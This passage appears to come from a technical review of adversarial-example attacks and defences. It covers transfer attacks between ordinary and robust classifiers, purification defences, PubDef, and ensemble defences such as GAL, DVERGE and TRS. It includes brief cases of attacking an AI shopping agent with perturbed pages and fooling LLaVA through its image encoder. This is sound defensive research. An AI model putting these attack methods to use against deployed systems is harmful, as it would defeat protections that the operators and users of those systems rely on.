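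The retrained copies matter more for transfer. An attacker who trains their own copy of the defence can lower MAPE's accuracy to 11 to 24 points below its clean accuracy. Adversarial training loses 26 to 29 points in the same test, although it lost at most 3 points to examples from ordinary networks.

Other purifiers also do badly once the attacker knows about them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an AI agent read web-shop pages that an attacker had perturbed. With JPEG cleaning, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the cleaning and 8.3% against one who attacked through it. Standard tests can hide this weakness. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers because of gradient masking. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*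 (2026) reports that purifiers are particularly vulnerable when the attacker computes the gradients accurately.

### Is robust-to-robust transfer a paradox?

In the toy classifiers, a defence can reduce white-box damage and still make transfer worse. Suppose adversarial training with a budget of 2 levels keeps the weights on the 60 shared pixels and sets the weights on the other 40, which carry no reliable signal, to zero. *S* falls from 10 to √60, or about 7.7, so a white-box perturbation of length 40 lowers the score by 310 instead of 400. But two models trained this way have identical weights, so *R* rises from 0.6 to 1, and a transferred perturbation of the same length also lowers the score by 310, compared with 240 between two ordinary models.

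*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports something similar in real networks. The researchers used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs at 16/255. Robust targets were 48.09% accurate on examples from ordinary surrogates but 13.16% on those from robust ones. Ordinary targets scored 32.88% and 26.58%, respectively. The researchers call this a paradox because adversarial training seems to have produced both more effective surrogates and more vulnerable targets.

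The training budget explains much of this result. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at 2/255 but tested transfer at 16/255, eight times that budget. White-box PGD had already cut these models' accuracy to between 2.8% and 12.8% at 5/255, so they had little protection left at 16/255. The surprising number is the 48.09%, which shows how poorly ordinary surrogates find weaknesses that certainly exist.

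The robust targets were less accurate on unaltered photographs, averaging 64.3% against 78.3% for the ordinary ones. Attacks made with robust surrogates therefore lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 51 points for the robust targets and 52 for the ordinary ones. As a share of clean accuracy, the robust targets lost 80% and the ordinary ones 66%. The pixel scale could have distorted the results, because some networks take brightness values from −1 to 1, where a budget of "1" means about 128 levels. The researchers avoided this by building the rescaling into every model.

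Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured transfer among four robust ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using only images that every model classified correctly. PGD examples crafted on one robust classifier fooled another between 1.4% and 13.6% of the time. Examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time. As a share of the white-box success rate on the same target, transfer success was 10% to 32% for robust surrogates and about 1% for the ordinary one. Robust classifiers therefore share some weaknesses, but each has few at this budget.

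The next table lists the three studies' results as the share of examples that fooled the target or, for Awad and colleagues, the share of clean accuracy lost. Arrows point from surrogate to target.

| Study and budget | Ordinary → ordinary | Robust → ordinary | Ordinary → robust | Robust → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, 4/255 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 4/255 | 2.8% | 5.6% (one pair) | 0.4% (one pair) | 5.8% |
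| Wang and colleagues, 16/255 | 6.2% | 78.5% | Not reported | 37.2% |
| Awad and colleagues, 16/255 | 58% | 66% | 25% | 80% |

A defender should assume that the attacker picks the better surrogate for each target. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the attacker's success rate is then 51.6% against the ordinary target and 8.9% against the robust one. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, the rates are 78.5% and 37.2%. At 4/255, they found similar results for both targets only because plain PGD transfers badly between ordinary networks of different designs. OPS, an attack built to transfer, succeeded 14.3% of the time between ordinary models and 5.9% between robust ones. The robust target is clearly worse only in the study that trained at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. Adversarial training is still worth using against transfer attacks if the training budget is close to the attacker's.

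### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether robust models are weak in the same places. Comparing gradients directly was not enough, because JPEG compression has no usable gradient and because robust models have near-zero gradients over much of the image, which blur the comparison. They drew what they call adversarial sensitivity maps instead. For a classifier with gradient *G*, each position *i* (one colour channel of one pixel) gets one of three values:

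$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sgn}(G_i) & \text{if } |G_i|>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold τ was $10^{-5}$. A value of +1 means that brightening the position raises the loss, −1 means that darkening it raises the loss, and 0 means that neither has much effect. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. In the toy case, the cosine is 0.6 between the maps of the two ordinary classifiers and 1 between those of the two robust ones.

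The similarity was close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier and positive for every pair of robust ones, and transfer rates followed the same pattern. Robust classifiers' maps concentrated on the object in the picture, while ordinary classifiers' maps looked like scattered noise. Awad and colleagues saw the same contrast with another method. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, and an ordinary one on feather texture and patches of background. Using one threshold for all models blanks out more of a robust model's map, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but Djilani and colleagues found the same alignment using plain gradients.

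Purifiers need a different map, based on how their output responds to noise. The researchers made five versions of an image, each with random noise of 16 levels. They ran a randomized purifier ten times on each version to average out its randomness, then compared the results with its output for the original image. A position gets 0 if the output there never changes by more than 2 levels. It gets −1 if the output always changes in the same direction, regardless of the noise's direction. Every other position gets +1, which marks it as sensitive and so still usable by an attacker.

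All the purifiers compared had overlapping sensitive regions. The maps also showed that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation into a fixed shift and rarely restore the original image. Stronger purifiers do this smoothing over more of the image.

### One attacked purifier exposes others

To see whether the overlap could be exploited, Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers (two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion models), each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. PGD run on the ResNet-50 alone succeeded against them 16% of the time on average, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They then ran PGD through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, averaging the gradient over five random runs, which took 2.3 minutes per image. The resulting examples succeeded against the other eight purifiers between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time.

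The reported average of 80.4% includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. At 8/255, every purifier failed at least 97% of the time.

A weak purifier can be a poor surrogate for a stronger one. Examples crafted through an averaging filter beat both simple filters almost every time, but they beat DiffPure, a stronger purifier, only 7.4% of the time. A weak purifier leaves much of the image sensitive, so the attacker uses the perturbation budget on positions that a stronger purifier then smooths over.

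The 80.4% figure also depends on the attacker knowing the classifier, since the same ResNet-50 was used behind every purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, because attacks built on the weak filters still failed against diffusion models. However, this does not show that the attack would survive a change of classifier. Between ordinary networks of different designs, PGD examples from a ResNet-50 succeeded only 2.8% of the time at this budget. The result is most relevant to a service that hides its purifier but runs a public classifier behind it.

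In multimodal models too, adversarial examples transfer better between robust encoders than from an ordinary encoder to a robust one. The researchers fitted LLaVA-1.5 with different image encoders and asked it questions about pictures. With perturbations of up to 4/255, examples made with the ordinary CLIP encoder caused wrong answers at most 0.6% of the time when the model used a robust encoder. Examples transferred between two robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, succeeded 11.6% and 11.8% of the time, close to the white-box rates of 12.8% and 13.8%. Both encoders are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their common base probably explains part of this transfer.

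### Adopting a published defence, or several

If a company deploys a robust model from a public leaderboard, an attacker can download the same weights. Training its own model by the published method is safer, but the public version is still a good surrogate. The company should then expect something like the 8.9% that Djilani and colleagues measured with a robust surrogate, rather than the 0.5% they measured with an ordinary one. Before relying on a purifier, the company should test it with attacks crafted through the strongest public purifier it can run.

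Hiding a model's robustness may help a little. Fenaux and colleagues argue for it because an attacker who guesses wrong about whether the model is robust picks a worse surrogate. But an attacker who can send two images can try one made with each kind of surrogate, so the benefit depends on how well the service limits retries.

Some defenders switch at random among several defences so that the attacker can't predict which one will process an input. Suppose one attack beats defence A 80% of the time and defence B 10% of the time, and another attack does the reverse. Using A alone would let the first attack succeed 80% of the time, while switching evenly between A and B limits either attack to 45%. This works only if the defences fail on different inputs. With Wang and colleagues' eight purifiers, the DDIM attack would succeed 79.5% of the time under even switching, compared with 58.0% against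 the best purifier alone. Switching also gives an attacker who resends the same picture another chance of getting a weaker purifier.

Fenaux and colleagues find that a concealed mixture of defences can improve robustness, which is consistent with this if the mixture is varied. But adding an ordinary classifier for variety would be a mistake. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the robust Swin-L withstood attacks from both kinds of surrogate better than the ordinary ResNet50, so every input sent to the ResNet50 would have raised the attacker's chances.

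## Training on perturbations made from public models

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model against every small perturbation, including those that only someone with its weights could compute, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A company that keeps its weights private may not need that much protection. It could instead train on the perturbations that outsiders are likely to send, which it can craft on the same public models they would use.

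### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 to fix the gradient masking they had found in one-step adversarial training. Because the examples come from the model being trained, training can lower the loss by making the examples weaker. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The examples also became weaker against other models. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made from the ordinary version and 31.1% of those made from the adversarially trained version.

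Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the model in training cannot weaken them. In each batch, the researchers replaced half of the images with one-step examples, crafted either on the current model or on one of two or three fixed networks. They tested the resulting models against 20 transfer attacks from three networks not used in training, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

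| Model and training | Unaltered images | One-step examples crafted on the model itself | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
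| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed network barely reduced the worst transfer error. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from generating the adversarial examples independently of the model being trained, and little from the variety of the examples.

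The Inception-ResNet from "Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy. After its release, most of the final entries built on it. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. An entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released model kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every submitted attack.

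A theoretical guarantee bounds the model's error on future transfer attacks, provided that they are not "much stronger" on average than those used in training, but later attacks were. In the 2017 tests, one-step examples transferred best and multi-step examples transferred poorly. Researchers soon found ways to make multi-step examples transfer, such as adding momentum to the steps or averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. With four ordinary surrogates, the best attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the best attack by then cut their strongest ImageNet model's accuracy to 22% at 16/255. They added that multi-step adversarial training, which had since become feasible on ImageNet, had superseded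 their method.

By 2025 the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet offered almost no protection at this budget. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* reports attacks that succeeded against it up to 98.0% of the time, using 20 ordinary public networks as surrogates. A simple momentum attack succeeded 69.1% of the time with four of those networks and 95.2% with all 20.

### PubDef's threat model

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) returned to training on adversarial examples made from other models, but aimed to stop a more narrowly defined attacker. This attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known transfer attack on it. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, does not have the target's weights or training data, and can send the target a few inputs but not enough for a query attack. The defender knows the same public models.

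*Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), a summary on the project's website, acknowledges that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones. The researchers chose it because such attacks require the fewest resources, so they expect these attacks to become the most common, and because measures such as secret weights and query monitoring do not stop them. The photo-sharing site described earlier faces roughly this attacker.

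### A game between attacker and defender

In this threat model, the attacker chooses one public model as a surrogate and one attack algorithm. With *s* public models and *a* algorithms, there are only *sa* possible attacks, so Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the defender tries to maximise accuracy and the attacker tries to minimise it.

In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate model against each attack and picks one at random to classify each input. Linear programming can find the best probabilities for the attacker and the defender. The researchers computed them for four public surrogates, with PGD as the only attack algorithm, and four defended models. When both sides played optimally, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. Each defended model did well against the surrogate it had trained on and worse against some of the others, so random switching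 averaged the good results with the bad.

A single model trained against all the attacks at once does better. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{sa}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv},i}),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the target with parameters θ, $x_{\mathrm{adv},i}$ is the image after attack *i*, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses attack *i*. With all four probabilities set to 1/4, the model was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accurate on the four attacks. A better strategy may exist, because no efficient method is known for solving this larger game.

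Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the perturbations depend only on the surrogate models, so the defender can compute them once in advance. But the defender then doesn't search for new weaknesses in the target itself during training.

In the toy classifier, training against one surrogate could produce a defence that works only against that surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's perturbation lowers the target's score by 240 through the 60 shared pixels. The target can compensate by giving the other 40 pixels weights opposite to the surrogate's. The surrogate's changes to those pixels then raise the score by 160, so it falls only from 150 to 70 and the answer is still "cat". A second surrogate would weight those 40 pixels differently, so its changes to them would roughly cancel out and the score would fall to about −90.

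### Choosing four surrogates

To avoid this, the training surrogates should be varied. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a surrogate had been trained mattered most, so they sorted public models into four types:

- ordinary models
- models adversarially trained with a limit on each pixel's change
- models adversarially trained with a limit on the perturbation's overall length
- models trained to cope with corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones

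They took the most robust public model of each of the three hardened types and one ordinary model, chosen arbitrarily. After training a target on PGD examples from these surrogates, they attacked it from every public model and swapped in any that did much more damage than the chosen model of its type. They made no swaps for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used three surrogates instead of four because public models of the overall-length type were hard to find.

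### Results against 264 attacks

The researchers tested PubDef against 264 attacks, made by pairing each of 24 public models, half ordinary and half hardened, with each of 11 attack algorithms. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the most damaging attack. DVERGE and TRS are defences that combine several models trained to have different weaknesses.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
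|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best public adversarially trained model of the same design | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% | Not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | Not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

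PubDef was more accurate than adversarial training with and without an attack, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it lost less than two points of clean accuracy compared with no defence. DVERGE scored very low on CIFAR-100 because it was not trained properly on that dataset.

The comparison with adversarial training is probably too favourable to PubDef on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The attack surrogates listed for those datasets appear to include the adversarially trained models used as baselines. Unless the evaluation excluded them, those baselines faced a white-box attack while PubDef faced only transfer attacks. That test is realistic for a company that deploys a public robust model unchanged, but not for one that trains its own. The CIFAR-10 list does not have this overlap, so the 19.8-point advantage there is the most reliable. The ImageNet baseline is also a ResNet-50 from 2020, and newer robust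 models such as Swin-L resist transfer attacks much better.

Each figure is for one attack applied to every image. An attacker who can send several versions of the same image, each made with a different attack, would succeed more often.

### Attacks that PubDef had not seen

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. The next table shows its accuracy under the most damaging attack of each kind.

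| Surrogate | Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | PGD, used in training | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| New | PGD | 90.3% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Used in training | New | 90.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| New | New | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

The losses are small, so PubDef did much more than memorise its surrogates' quirks. The new surrogates were not entirely new on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because attacks from all the public models had guided the one swap on each dataset. On ImageNet, new algorithms caused larger losses than new surrogates. This should concern defenders, because new algorithms also defeated ensemble adversarial training, and the 11 algorithms in this test date from 2022 or earlier.

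PubDef may also be vulnerable to attacks that use several surrogates at once. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four surrogates, one of each training type, and ran all 11 algorithms on each group. The best of these attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the best single-surrogate attack. But Tramèr and colleagues had also found no advantage in attacking three surrogates together, and their model later fell to attacks using 20 surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues left stronger multi-surrogate attacks to future work, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* tested its method on older defences. *TransferBench* argues that earlier tests of such attacks overstated their success, partly because they neglected robust targets. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy PubDef would lose to stronger attacks.

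### What the choice of surrogates contributes

Sitawarin and colleagues retrained PubDef on CIFAR-10 with one surrogate missing each time.

| Surrogate left out | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Adversarially trained, per-pixel limit | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Adversarially trained, overall-length limit | 95.0% | 60.1% |
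| Trained on corrupted images | 94.9% | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the type of surrogate left out of training. Protection carried over in only one direction. A target trained against only the overall-length surrogate was more than 80% accurate on attacks from the per-pixel type, but training against the per-pixel surrogate gave little protection against attacks from the overall-length type. Similarly, training against the corruption-trained surrogate protected the target from attacks made with ordinary surrogates.

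Once every type was represented, training on more models (8, 12 or all 24) raised adversarial accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Picking one model of each type at random gave an average of 77.3%, while picking models without regard to type gave 62.9%, which is worse than adversarial training. A defender who uses the method for a different task should therefore spend effort on finding the right surrogates, and should expect weaker protection if attackers use a type of model that was missing from training.

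The researchers also adapted TRS to push a single target's gradients away from those of fixed public models, without training on the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this gave 49.9% adversarial accuracy and 86.1% clean accuracy.

The weighting of the attacks mattered mainly on ImageNet. Picking one attack at random for each training step gave 58.6% adversarial accuracy, using all of them gave 62.3%, and giving more weight to attacks with a higher loss gave 63.0%. On CIFAR-10, the random method did about as well as any other.

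### Training cost

If *T* is the time for one pass through the data in adversarial training, 50 passes take 50*T*. PubDef first takes 16*T* to craft four versions of every image on each of four surrogates, then 0.2*T* for each of the 50 passes, for a total of 26*T*. A defender who retrains the model can reuse the stored examples. Crafting one version of each image instead of four lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, and by the same formula would cut the total to 14*T*. These figures apply to the random method, so the best ImageNet model would have taken longer.

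### Do transferable perturbations occupy few dimensions?

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef works against unseen attacks because transferable perturbations occupy only a small part of the available space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so it can be perturbed in 3,072 independent directions. If transferable perturbations mostly lie within a few of these dimensions, a model can learn to resist them from a few examples.

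To test this, they measured the cosine between pairs of perturbations of the same image. It averaged 0.23 within the per-pixel type, 0.24 within the overall-length type and 0.17 between these two types. Within the ordinary type it averaged 0.04, where unrelated perturbations would average about 0. For three test images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations within each of the two adversarially trained types.

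This evidence is weak. Each of those two types had four surrogates and 11 algorithms, so each image had only 44 perturbations per type, which cannot span more than 44 dimensions. Different algorithms run on the same surrogate probably also produce similar perturbations, which would make them cluster even if the surrogates had nothing in common. The researchers acknowledge that the cosines do not explain why PubDef resists attacks from unseen ordinary models, which are the easiest surrogates to obtain. Their experiments with missing surrogates are better evidence that some types of model share weaknesses, but give no information about the number of dimensions.

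Tramèr and colleagues had earlier counted how many perpendicular directions around an image led to a wrong answer. For an ordinary Inception v3, 30% of images had more than 50 such directions, but after ensemble adversarial training only a small fraction of images had many. Their search used the model's own gradient, so it could have missed directions that a search using a surrogate would find.

### Attackers outside the threat model

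An attacker who has PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD for enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend PubDef only for models whose weights can stay secret. They tested only perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount, so their results do not cover other changes, such as rotating the picture or adding a sticker.

PubDef's most serious limit for a hosted service is that it excludes private surrogates. An attacker could collect training images, label them by hand or with the target's outputs, and train a surrogate that PubDef's developers never considered. They accept that this could defeat the defence but did not measure the effect. The MAPE denoiser, also trained on public models' perturbations, lost 11 to 24 points to attacks from retrained copies, which gives a rough idea of the possible loss.

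An attacker could also use a PubDef model as a new type of surrogate, either a published one or one trained with PubDef's public code. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of their ensemble-trained models resisted adversarial examples made on another, but they used the weak attacks of 2017. More recently, Fenaux and colleagues found that using a defended surrogate greatly improved the four attacks that worked best against defended targets. Anyone deploying PubDef should train a second copy and test the first against adversarial examples made on it.

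### Query attacks

PubDef alone gives little protection against query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues ran Square, a query attack that uses the target's scores, against CIFAR-10 models with and without random noise added to each input. The table gives the noise level as a standard deviation.

| Noise | Model | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
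| None | Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| None | PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.01 | Undefended | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | Adversarially trained | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.01 | PubDef | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| 0.02 | Undefended | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.02 | Adversarially trained | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| 0.02 | PubDef | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef's accuracy fell to 8.8% after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 0.3%, slightly below the undefended model's 1.8%. Returning only labels would not fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a label-only attack needed a perturbation about 1.7 times as large to fool PubDef as to fool the undefended model, compared with 5.6 times for the adversarially trained model.

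Noise raised PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. The true protection may be lower, because an attacker with more queries can average the noise out. Noise hardly affects the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy, so PubDef's lead shrinks from 10.8 points without noise to 3.9 at the higher noise level.

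## Training models whose gradients differ

PubDef trains one model to resist perturbations made on other models. An older family of defences trains several models together as an ensemble and combines their answers, aiming to prevent any single perturbation from fooling most of them. Each member of the ensemble can stay fragile as long as its weaknesses differ from the others'. This should reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, because the members can keep using fragile patterns in the data.

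### Three members and a vote

Suppose three toy classifiers, A, B and C, each give the cat picture a score of +150, and the service returns the majority answer. All three weights have the same sign on 25 of the 100 pixels. The other 75 pixels form three groups of 25, and in each group a different classifier has the opposite sign from the other two. Any two classifiers then have the same sign on 50 pixels and opposite signs on the other 50, so the cosine between their gradients is 0.

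| Perturbation, up to 4 levels per pixel | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +150 | +150 | +150 | Cat |
| Crafted on A | −250 | +150 | +150 | Cat |
| Crafted on the sign that most members share | −50 | −50 | −50 | Dog |

The ensemble withstands the attack on A but not the one in the third row, which moves each pixel against the gradient sign shared by at least two members. Each member's gradient matches that majority sign on 75 pixels and has the opposite sign on 25, so the member's score falls by 4 × (75 − 25) = 200. This single perturbation fools all three members, even though their gradients are perpendicular everywhere.

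### Penalising aligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty to the training loss for members whose input gradients point the same way. With *N* members, where $L_i$ is the loss of member *i* and $g_i$ its input gradient, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i \;+\; \lambda\,\log\!\!\sum_{1\le a<b\le N}\!\!\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

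The second term, the gradient alignment loss (GAL), smoothly approximates the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients. Its weight λ, set to 0.5, balances clean accuracy against robustness. The members also needed leaky ReLU activations, because ordinary ReLU sets many gradient entries to zero, which leaves the penalty few nonzero entries to act on.

They attacked ensembles of five ResNet-20s with adversarial examples made on a separately trained ensemble of the same design. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At three times that budget, adversarial accuracy was only 11.7%. Adding the penalty to ensemble adversarial training raised the lowest accuracy under attack at the smaller budget from 65.9% to 71.3%.

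### DVERGE

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *DVERGE* that gradient directions are a poor measure of shared weaknesses. Their method instead extracts the fragile features that one member of the ensemble uses and trains the others to ignore them.

Take a picture *x* of a cat and another picture $x_s$ of a ship, whose label is $y_s$. The first step changes the ship slightly until a layer *l* of member *j* responds to it much as it responds to the cat:

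$$x'_j=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of that layer. A person still sees a ship, but member *j* now tends to see a cat. The second step trains every other member *i* to call the picture a ship, by minimising

$$\sum_{j\ne i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

The members take turns, and the features come from a new randomly chosen layer in each pass through the data. A member never trains on perturbations made against itself, as it would in adversarial training, so it can keep fragile features that the others do not use. The models that supply the perturbations also keep changing, whereas in ensemble adversarial training they stay fixed.

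In a three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. When Yang and colleagues retested GAL, more than 80% of examples still transferred between two of its three members. They then attacked whole ensembles, which averaged their members' probabilities instead of voting. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for eight-member ensembles, with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

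| Training | Clean | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained with the same defence | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | Not reported | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | Not reported | 40.8% |

Adding members improved DVERGE, which scored 51.0% with three, but lowered GAL's score from 39.8% with three to 21.7% with eight. Training takes 10.5 hours for three DVERGE members, 11.5 for adversarial training and 1 for ordinary training, so DVERGE's main advantage over adversarial training is clean accuracy. The combination in the last row looks like the best choice against ordinary surrogates.

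Adversarial examples can still transfer often between some members of a DVERGE ensemble. In an ensemble of five trained with a larger budget for the first step, 79% of the examples made on the second member fooled the fourth.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical account of when two models fail together. For a targeted attack of overall length ε on two models, its upper bound is

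$$\Pr(\text{both fooled}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar R}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack, which measures how far the attacker has to lower that loss. *B* is the greatest length of either gradient, and $\bar R$ is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input. β limits how fast the gradients change between inputs, so a larger β means a less smooth model. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

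The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, an attacker can aim halfway between them and still get 71% of the full effect on each model. Changing the gradients from identical to perpendicular lowers the term in brackets by only 15%, from 2 to 1.71, whereas halving *B* halves the whole gradient term. Smaller gradients would also help in the voting example. If the three members had weights half as large but still scored the cat at +150, the shared perturbation would lower each score by 100 instead of 200, and all three would still answer "cat".

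The β term addresses a different failure, in which gradients change so quickly that they can be perpendicular at the original image but line up a short distance away. Two models' boundaries can even nearly coincide while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, as with two rough surfaces whose small bumps slope in different directions. Smoothness makes the angle between the gradients at the image a better guide to the angle nearby.

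Smoothness also has a drawback when the models' gradients are similar. Under the paper's lower bound, an attack that works on one such model must also fool the other at a certain minimum rate, and that minimum rises as the models get smoother. Smooth models therefore have a low upper limit on transfer only if their gradients differ.

For each pair of members, TRS training therefore adds two penalties:

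$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_1,g_2)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|g_1(\hat x)\|_2+\|g_2(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

The first penalty uses the absolute value because GAL's version rewards two members for having opposite gradients, so that evidence for a cat in one is evidence against it in the other. The second penalty searches a small region around each image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. It acts on *B* directly and on β indirectly.

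Both penalties matter in the experiments. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GAL | 8.3% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% |
| TRS, cosine penalty only | 0.0% |
| TRS, with gradients shortened only at the image itself | 15.7% |
| TRS, complete | 50.5% |

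Even with twice that budget, a one-step attack did far less damage than PGD, leaving the cosine-only ensemble with 56.1% accuracy. Testing with one-step attacks alone would therefore have greatly overstated this defence's robustness.

Against transfer attacks from ordinary ensembles, TRS did about as well as DVERGE at very small budgets and better at large ones. At a budget of 0.06, or about 15 levels, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble was below 6%. The bound doesn't guarantee any of these figures, because it depends on the largest cosine at any input, and training lowers the cosine only on the images used in training.

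### Later evaluations

Neither DVERGE nor TRS makes its individual members robust. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested three-member versions of both on CIFAR-10 and found that no member could withstand an attack aimed at it. The paper also examined services that pick one member at random for each input. An attack designed for this random selection did much more damage to both TRS and DVERGE than the standard attack did. A service that runs one random member to save computing should not rely on the robustness figures for the full ensemble.

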